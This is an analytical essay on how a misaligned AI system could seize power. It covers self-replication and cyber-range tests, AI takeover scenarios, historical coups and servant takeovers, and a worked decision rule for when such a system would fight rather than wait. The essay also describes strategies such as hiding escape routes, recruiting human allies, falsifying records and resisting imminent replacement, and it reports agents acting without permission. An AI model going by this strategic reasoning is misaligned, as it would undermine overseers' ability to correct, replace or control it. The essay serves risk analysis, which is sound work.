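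Small models avoid much of this problem. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) describes tests at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models, but only in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security measures from these tests, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and they did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

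Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Geo News reported in *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. His scepticism seems fair regarding immediate danger, but it doesn't address the projection.

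Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. Nobody could stop such a network by switching off one site. But a model small enough to run on television boxes is much weaker than the best models, which need expensive hardware in buildings with owners, guards and electricity meters. Until small models become much better, at least, an escaped system would have to choose between being hard to find and being highly capable.

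### Breaking into company networks

A system would have to break into defended networks to take control of better hardware or to sabotage an institution from outside. AISI measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one range, The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers across four subnetworks and takes 32 steps to attack completely. Results improved quickly during 2026.

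| AISI's report | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | The newer Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |

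The April and May results came from small networks with no active defence. In July, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, a harder test, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and separate systems for administrators. AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it deliberately left no route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network, and they did so by forming hypotheses about its defences, testing them and building their own tools.

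GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, a figure that may refer to a single fast run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

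Several features made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real target. Help Net Security reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no human or AI responded to the attack. The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and old equipment that most companies have, although old equipment would often help an attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

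AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them. Results on real software are less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the most difficult tier. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a different AISI test.

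None of these tests measures institutional power. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy files or stop machines, but the company can disconnect the network, restore it from backups and change the password. An AI system would control the company's decisions only if it kept its access while staff tried to remove it, and made them give in before they succeeded. AISI's ranges end at the point where staff would start trying to remove the system.

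### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity in a conflict. His essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, leaves aside why they would want to. It assumes that AI systems can do any intellectual work a human can do remotely, and that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. In his view, they could win without being smarter than people because there could be so many of them.

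The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapted figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a human-level system that arrives around 2036:

10^30 operations to train ÷ 10^14 operations per second to run = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

A developer that reused its training computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

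The total depends entirely on the ratio between the two inputs, so if a copy needed ten times as much computing, the same hardware would run 30 million. Current prices give another rough check. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, and at that rate 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, nearly the annual output of the United States. This doesn't refute the estimate, because a developer would pay less to run its own model and prices may fall a long way by 2036. It does suggest that a rebellion on this scale would need most of the world's AI hardware, which people would have had to build and switch on first.

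Karnofsky expects them to do that, because the copies would be profitable. The systems would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, much as people under a hated government avoid hopeless uprisings. They would then need what he calls an AI headquarters, a place where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies, recruited through promises, money, deception or threats, could rent the property in their own names. Or the systems could falsify a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing ordinary work. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies might deter attack, as many small countries do.

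He thinks limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger. Even if people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, a single escaped system could rent or break into the rest and copy itself there.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, base their argument on superior ability instead of numbers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals that nobody intended, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. They think people would lose the conflict even though nobody can say how, just as someone playing chess against the best engine can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. They add that the weaker side may not understand the weapons it faces, just as the Aztecs could not have worked out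 what guns did by looking at Spanish ships.

The book illustrates this with a fictional system called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computing power, and works through people who don't know whom they are helping. It eventually releases an engineered disease. The survivors need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more hardware and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an example of how people could lose, not a forecast. The story combines the two routes in an unusual order, with an attack that makes people more dependent on the attacker.

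The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. An engine that begins with a king and two pawns will lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces, because it has no winning move to find. A newly escaped system might have a few rented servers against armies, police forces and other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the real world has far more possible moves than a chessboard, including technologies that people haven't discovered. They may be right, but discoveries usually need experiments, which take time and equipment. They and their critics disagree largely about how much a superintelligence could achieve by thought alone, and tests on simulated networks can't settle that.

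### Coordination, secrecy and electricity

Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the copies coordinate. Critics object that many companies and governments will have AI systems, so no single group could defeat the rest. He replies that this balance doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people. That is true, but it's unclear why they would. Copies of one model share their weights, which might give them similar goals, but they also follow different instructions. Systems from different developers would have even less in common. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs on a shared program, and the copies attacked each other with self-replicating malware. This is weak evidence about a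 rebellion, since the jobs were incompatible by design, but it shows that identical weights don't guarantee an alliance.

A plan becomes harder to keep secret as more AI copies know about it. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, perhaps through a careless message or odd behaviour in a safety test. Among 300 million copies, that would happen about 300 times a year, while 1,000 copies would probably keep the secret for centuries. A small group could plan alone and call on the others at the last moment, but it would have to trust them to join a plan they had no part in making. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that populations can go from peace to revolt quickly once they see a chance of winning.

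The systems would also need people to keep their computers running. A data centre that loses mains electricity can run on backup generators only until the fuel runs out. Chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes specialised factories, shipping and thousands of skilled workers. This dependence gives people power over AI systems, in Emerson's terms. A system that wrecked the electricity grid to defeat a government would soon stop working too, so it would do better to threaten the grid than to destroy it. Robots that could run power stations, make chips and repair each other would remove this dependence, which is why the headquarters Karnofsky describes has factories as well as servers.

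Until then, people could in principle cut off a hostile system's electricity and parts, but they would have to know where it was. The crew at a power station can't tell which of its customers is renting servers to a fugitive AI, and a chip factory that sells through distributors may not know who ends up with its chips. If the system's human allies pay their bills, the workers it depends on will keep it running without knowing that it exists.

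## Have insiders or outsiders more often taken power from rulers?

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people who work for them. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Members of the leader's inner circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

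Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers took part. A coup combines the two routes to power. A colonel who arrests the president got his tanks through promotion, much as an AI system might get its access through co-option, but the arrest itself is confrontation because nobody authorized it. Svolik's figures therefore show that people who overthrow dictators usually start inside the regime, not that they gain power peacefully. The figures also leave out the purest kind of co-option, in which a minister makes every decision for a ruler who stays in office, because they cover only rulers who left office.

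### Coups and uprisings

Insiders could account for most removals because they succeed more often or because they try more often. Suppose officers attempt 100 coups and 50 succeed, while crowds attempt ten uprisings and eight succeed. Officers would be responsible for 50 of the 58 removals, although crowds succeeded 80% of the time and officers only 50%. To compare success rates, researchers also have to count the failed attempts by each group.

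*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It includes only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt by Soviet hardliners, who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne still update the data and provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

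Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. This probably makes coups look more successful than they are, since a plot that the police break up has also failed. When Powell and Thyne checked earlier lists of coups, they rejected 167 entries because nobody had openly tried to take power. If all of those had been real plots, counting them as failures would lower the success rate to about 36%. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes thwarted conspiracies in its coup data.

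*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) gives the best-known figures for outsiders. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the data to 2019 and found almost the same overall rates, but a sharp recent decline. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones had succeeded.

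| Researchers | What they counted | What success meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | Authoritarian leaders who lost office unconstitutionally, 1946–2008 | No success rate, since every leader in the data fell | Insiders removed 68% |
| Powell and Thyne | Open attempts by soldiers or officials to unseat a chief executive, 1950–2010 | Holding power for seven days | 49.7% succeeded |
| Stephan and Chenoweth | Major resistance campaigns, 1900–2006 | Reaching the stated aim within two years of the campaign's end | 53% of nonviolent and 26% of violent campaigns succeeded |

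Coups and nonviolent campaigns have similar success rates, but success is defined differently for each. A coup counts as successful even if the officers lose the capital a month after seizing it. A movement that demands independence for ten years and wins local self-government counts only as what Stephan and Chenoweth call a limited success. They also worry that their data overrepresent successful campaigns, because a movement that the police crush in its first weeks may leave no record. These figures therefore don't show that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to succeed than coups.

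Outsiders often need insiders to win. Stephan and Chenoweth found that, among campaigns that governments met with violence, success was more than four times as likely when large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders. Such defections occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Some soldiers may have changed sides because the government was already losing, so defections may not account for all of the difference in success. But they can leave a government with no way to clear the streets, as happened in Serbia in 2000 when the security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

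### Servants who took over

Data on coups show when a ruler fell but not how a servant became strong enough to replace him. Gaining that strength can take generations, as it did among the Franks, whose kingdom covered much of modern France, Belgium and western Germany. Under the Merovingian dynasty, the king's chief household officer, called the mayor of the palace, controlled access to the king and influenced who received royal land, so ambitious nobles had to please the mayor. Several kings inherited the throne as children, and mayors governed in their names. One family, the Carolingians, eventually made the office hereditary.

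When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and ruled until his own death in 741. His sons installed another Merovingian as king in 743, probably to quiet their opponents. In 751 one of the sons, Pepin, sent this last Merovingian king to a monastery and took the crown. Carolingian writers say Pope Zachary had agreed that whoever held the power should have the title of king.

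About a century earlier, the mayor Grimoald had put his own son on the throne, and rivals had Grimoald killed. By Pepin's time the family had held practical control for several more decades, and few nobles still depended on the king. The Carolingians also fought rival nobles for the mayor's office, so they used confrontation against competitors as well as co-option against the kings. The writers who portrayed the last Merovingians as useless worked for the dynasty that replaced them and may have exaggerated.

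In Egypt, the servants were slave soldiers called Mamluks. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Turkic boys and young men, had them trained as cavalry and converted to Islam, and made them the core of his army. Free troops had deserted him earlier, whereas Mamluks had no local families or estates and owed their careers to the man who bought them.

The sultan died in November 1249, while a French crusader army was advancing on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed the death, and the Mamluks helped to defeat the crusaders. The sultan's son Turanshah succeeded him and began giving senior posts to his own followers. The Mamluks murdered Turanshah in May 1250. Shajar al-Durr reigned for about three months, then married a Mamluk commander, Aybak, who became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

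The old sultan solved the problem of disloyalty, but only for his own lifetime, because his soldiers were loyal to him and not to his dynasty or the state. When his heir tried to replace them, they had an army against his few followers and stood to lose everything if they waited.

The English East India Company gained an official position in the Mughal empire largely by force. It had traded in Bengal for decades, and an imperial grant of 1717 exempted it from customs duties. In 1757 its army defeated the nawab, the ruler of the province, at Plassey. The Company had conspired with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back and became nawab in return. In 1764 the Company won a larger battle at Buxar against the emperor Shah Alam II and his allies. The next year the emperor made it his diwan, or chief revenue officer, for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in exchange for 2.6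 million rupees a year.

The emperor had just lost a war to the Company when he made this grant, so it was not co-option in the ordinary sense. It was still valuable, because the Company could take over an existing administration, with records and local officials, and demand taxes in the emperor's name from landholders who were used to paying them. The revenue then paid for more soldiers. Official permission could be useful in the same way to an AI system that won a confrontation with a ministry, since the ministry's staff would go on doing their jobs.

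### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small force can defeat a far larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he captured the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo says that Afonso completed his plan. This overstates his success, because he failed to take Aden, a port that guards the Red Sea.

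Technology helped the invaders, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. In his view, the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had practised on earlier conquests.

Above all, they found allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these warriors came from cities that resented Aztec rule. The conquerors also won by gaining control of people whom others already obeyed. Cortés had earlier taken the Aztec emperor hostage and governed the capital through him. Pizarro did the same to the Inca emperor and later ruled through puppet emperors.

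Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might take over without overwhelming technology or a war of robots against humans. He imagines one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

The main objection to his argument is that disease may have won these wars, in which case they are evidence about epidemics and not about small, cunning forces. Smallpox and other European infections killed a huge proportion of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

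Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had held the emperor captive and killed him before smallpox mattered. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped by spreading chaos, but points out that chaos is common in history. He also thinks the Spaniards would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed nine in ten of the local people. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a state that loses most of its people also loses generals, tax collectors and harvests, and may be unable to use the strength it has left. His reply is fairly convincing for Cortés but weak for Pizarro.

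The choice of cases is also a problem. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors' few successes were not accompanied by many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. Florida had no emperor to capture, and small forces did best against centralised states, where they could command millions of people through a captured ruler.

### How rulers guard against insiders

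Some rulers have learned to protect themselves from their own officers. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Assad seized power in November 1970 and was still president when the article appeared 29 years later.

All three regimes gave sensitive posts to relatives or to members of a trusted ethnic or religious group. The regimes also built a second armed force beside the regular army, and several security agencies that spied on the army and on each other and could report directly to the leader. A colonel who wanted to seize the palace would have to defeat or recruit troops he didn't command, and anyone he approached might inform on him. The regimes also encouraged regular officers to become military specialists, and spent heavily on all these measures.

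Rotating troops and their commanders serves a similar purpose. The founder of China's Song dynasty was a general whose troops put him on the throne in 960. He and his successors regularly moved units and commanders so that soldiers would not become attached to one general.

These measures seem to help, but researchers disagree about how much. Erica De Bruin's research, introduced in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, indicates that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep security forces outside the military's command. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, based on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that such measures give a ruler time but leave the risk of a coup high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best defence depends on who is plotting, since senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different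 motives and opportunities.

Rulers also have a limited supply of people they can trust to protect them. Quinlivan gives the example of the Alawites, the Assads' religious minority, who made up 12% of Syria's population. Even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered fewer than 14 per 1,000 Syrians, and a government in a serious internal conflict may need 20. Assad therefore had to employ people he trusted less. Quinlivan also concluded that the Iraqi and Syrian armies could not fight at full strength while their leaders diverted resources to protecting themselves.

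Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a mathematical model to argue that the problem is less severe than it sounds. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies. If a general has a 60% chance of taking the capital and then a 50% chance of holding off an invader, he has only a 30% chance of ending up in power. A serious foreign threat can therefore make an army more loyal.

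An army can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to fight for the old one. Syria's army also failed to defend its ruler, though hardly because it was competent. The Assad family had kept its officers from seizing power for 54 years, but when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024, much of the army stopped fighting and Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar fled.

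Rulers can instead keep their guards content by sharing power with them. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time. They attribute this to leaders sharing power with the commanders they fought beside, who have learned to trust the leaders' promises.

The dilemma also applies to AI. A system that defends a ministry's network needs to see traffic, change settings and lock out intruders, and the same access would let it lock out the ministry. Buying systems from several vendors is the closest equivalent to keeping a parallel army. But the reassuring argument about foreign threats applies here only if the system would also lose something when the ministry's enemies won.

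### From officers to AI systems

Servants turned on their masters less often than historical records suggest, because chroniclers wrote about Pepin and mostly ignored the stewards who ran a great estate for 30 years and handed it back. Svolik's 205 coups amount to about three a year. If there were 50 dictatorships at any time, each with 100 people well placed to lead a coup (both numbers are guesses), only about one such person in 1,500 succeeded in any year. Insiders can therefore carry out most seizures of power even though very few insiders ever attempt one. The data are more useful for guessing where an AI system that seized power would start than for guessing whether one would try.

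Human plotters also differ from AI systems in ways that affect the safeguards. Rotating commanders works because each new commander is a different person with different friends. If a ministry replaces one copy of a model with another, the new copy has the same goals. Rival forces offer little protection if both run on the same model and the copies cooperate. However, a ministry can test a copy thousands of times in simulated crises before giving the system any authority, which rulers could not do with human soldiers.

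AI systems could act faster than any officer, but a coup also depends on how other people respond. Quinlivan, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, describes a successful coup as one in which a small group rapidly seizes power and the rest of the government and the population quickly accept it. Software might take control of a ministry's communications in seconds, but thousands of officials would still need time to decide whose orders to follow, and they might use that time to shut the software down.

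Legal standing may be the largest difference between these insiders and an AI system. Pepin could become king, Aybak sultan, and the Company the emperor's diwan. An AI system cannot hold such an office under present law, so it would have to leave a human in office and govern in that person's name, as the Carolingians did before 751.

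## When would an AI system with its own goals wait inside, and when would it fight?

An AI system inside a ministry could face a choice between waiting and fighting, and it would have more reason to fight if it might be replaced while it waited. The Carolingians and the Mamluks faced a similar choice when they already held much of the real power. The last Merovingian kings were too weak to replace the Carolingians, who governed the Frankish kingdom for decades before they took its crown. Turanshah, the sultan of Egypt, had begun to replace the Mamluks with his own followers, and they killed him within months of his accession.

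This section makes the strong assumption that the system is misaligned, keeps the same goals from one task to the next, and picks actions partly for their effects months or years later. A system without all three traits would not face the choice between waiting and fighting.

### A rule for when to fight

Suppose the system can try to seize control of the ministry today, or carry on with its work and try later. Fighting today has the higher expected value if:

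p0·V − (1 − p0)·c > s·[p1·V − (1 − p1)·c] + b

The left side is the value of fighting today. V is how much control is worth to the system, p0 is the chance that an attempt today succeeds, and c is the loss if it fails. The right side is the value of waiting. A later attempt has a different chance of success, p1, but by then the developer may have retrained the system or replaced it with one that has other goals. The chance that the original system's goals survive until then is s. In the meantime, the system gains b by taking part in the ministry's work, such as influence over decisions that affect its goals.

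Being replaced has a value of zero, so c includes only the losses from a failed attempt beyond replacement itself. For example, the developer might track down other systems with the same goals, or abandon the training method that produced them.

Suppose control is worth 100 to a logistics system in a secure position, and a failed attempt to take it is worth −20. An attempt has a 10% chance of success today and a 50% chance later. The system's goals have a 30% chance of surviving until the later attempt, and it gains 5 by staying at work. Fighting today is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and waiting is worth 0.3 × (50 − 10) + 5 = 17. The system therefore waits, although it will probably lose its goals before it can act on them.

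Now suppose the ministry will replace the system next week. Its goals have only a 2% chance of surviving, it has nothing more to gain from its work, and a failed attempt would bring nothing worse than the deletion it already expects. Fighting is now worth 10 and waiting is worth 1, so the system fights, even though an attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. This is why researchers have built tests in which a model learns that its developer is about to replace it.

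Three numbers differ between these cases. Changing them one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Situation | c | s | b | Fighting today | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure position | 20 | 0.3 | 5 | −8 | 17 |
| Replacement is near, but failure is still costly | 20 | 0.02 | 5 | −8 | 5.8 |
| Failure costs nothing, but replacement is not near | 0 | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Replacement is near and failure costs nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
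| The same, with nothing to gain from staying at work | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With these numbers, the system fights only when it is about to be replaced and has nothing to lose. If it is about to be replaced but would still lose 20 by failing, a 10% chance of success isn't worth the risk. If it has nothing to lose but isn't about to be replaced, it does better to wait for the 50% chance. The two conditions will often occur together, because a system that is about to disappear has little left to lose. The exception is a system whose goals other copies share, because its failure could still set those copies back.

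A system that doesn't fight can be more dangerous than one that does. The secure system has a 15% chance of eventually taking control (30% of 50%), while the cornered system that fights has a 10% chance. If the ministry could replace the cornered system without giving it an opportunity to fight, the risk would fall to 1%. A ministry that wants to be safe should therefore be careful about how it replaces a system, and shouldn't be reassured by years of peace with a system it never replaces.

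The system may also misjudge its chances. In the secure position, it would fight if it estimated its chance of success today at more than about 31%. A system that believed it had a 35% chance, when it really had 10%, would attack and usually fail. If many systems faced the same choice, those that attacked early would mostly be the ones that overrated themselves. People who watched them fail would learn little about the abilities of the systems still waiting.

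If failure carries no penalty and the developer has a 20% chance each year of training the system's goals away, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the chance of success grows by more than a quarter. A system whose chances would rise from 10% to 15% would wait, and one whose chances would rise from 20% to 24% would fight. But a system that already gets most of what it wants from running the ministry's depots has a large b and may never have a reason to fight, in which case it would rely on co-option alone.

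### Why not make a deal?

A fight destroys things that both sides could use, so an AI system and an institution that understood their odds of winning should be able to settle on terms that reflect those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to reach such settlements. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it but would lose 10 in the fighting. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

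One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia had no reason to believe Japan's leaders if they said how good their army was, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI system that had found a way out of its developer's network would have a similar problem. It could get better terms by proving that it can escape, but the proof would show the developer which hole to close. If the system kept the route secret, the developer might underestimate it and press ahead with a replacement.

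The other main obstacle is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither has a reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly will be killed and can't retaliate.

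Peace is harder to keep when striking first brings a larger advantage. If the side that attacks first wins 70% of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 15% of the stakes by fighting, each can expect 55% from a surprise attack. No peace could satisfy both, because together they would need 110% of the stakes. Fearon doubts that advantages this large have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before then. The theory may fit software better than it fit armies. A developer can delete a model from its own servers very quickly but can't delete copies that have already left, so whoever moves first may gain nearly everything.

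Fearon thinks shifts in power have mattered more. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to invade. Suppose an agency and an AI system contend for control of the agency's decisions over ten years, with each year worth 10. If the agency forced a showdown today, it would have a 70% chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won, so a showdown is worth 60 to it. In a year it will depend on the system so heavily that its chance of winning falls to 20%, and a showdown over the remaining nine years will be worth only 8. The system would then have no reason to offer more than 8. Even if the system conceded the whole first year, the agency would get only 18 by waiting, compared with 60 from a showdown today. The system could promise to be generous later, but nothing would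 force it to keep that promise.

Fearon's argument implies that the agency should remove the system today, provided both sides can see the balance of power changing. But the steps that make an agency dependent on a system look like savings, and perhaps nobody at the agency will think of them as a loss of power. Co-option can therefore make a system stronger without provoking anyone to strike first, which gives it a large advantage over an open build-up of money and computers.

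The same theory implies different strategies for different AI systems. AI as a whole is growing more capable, but any single model is usually in relative decline because its developer will soon train a better one. A model would have good reason to wait if it could expect its successors to share its goals, but it would have to act soon if it expected them to have different ones.

Some disputes seem impossible to settle because they are over something indivisible, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually add payments or take turns, and Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are commitment problems too. Whether a developer retrains a system also looks like a yes-or-no question. The developer could offer to keep a copy of the old system running on a small budget, but the system couldn't make the developer keep its word.

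A proposed amnesty for misaligned systems faces the same difficulty. A government or developer would promise a system some of what it wants, perhaps its own data centre, in return for admitting its real goals. Researchers could then question it to work out where its training had gone wrong. Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, worries more that people would break the promise than that AI systems would reject it, especially if the public panicked about a misaligned system that was still running. He would like somebody important to set up a framework in advance that guarantees the bargain. The offer would also have to be worth more to the system than its alternatives. With the numbers above, the secure system would need more than 17, while the one that faces deletion next week would accept anything over 10.

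### Legal rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, proposes to solve the problem of trust by giving AI systems some legal rights. It treats humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. The article focuses on systems of roughly human ability, which can harm people but can't be sure of winning.

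| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is passive, and 1,000 instead of nothing if its opponent also attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

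The numbers are only illustrative, but Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AI systems into a game of this kind. AI systems are property, and if a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The old system already expects the worst that anyone can do to it, so the threat of punishment won't deter it from resisting, and its c in the rule above is zero.

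They consider a right not to be deleted too fragile a remedy. Such a right takes value from people and gives it to AI systems, so people would always be tempted to withdraw it. It also works only for some payoffs. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worth more to the system than revolt, and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. This is possible if an unopposed attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999.

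Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. No contract could reliably prevent a war between humans and AI systems, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce billions of small exchanges. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 that an attack would bring.

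This sum depends on how long each side expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight because they are distant or may never arrive. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges aren't always enough. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is 3,000, however long both sides are willing to continue. Trade beats an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. At one exchange a day, the relationship would have to last more than four and a half years on average. A system that expected its developer to replace it within a year would expect far too few exchanges for trade to beat an attack, unless its new rights also protected it from replacement.

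Even very profitable trade would not remove the danger completely. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that attacking would still be the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, but they hope legal rights would show AI systems that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. But neither side in these studies could expect to become vastly more capable than the other.

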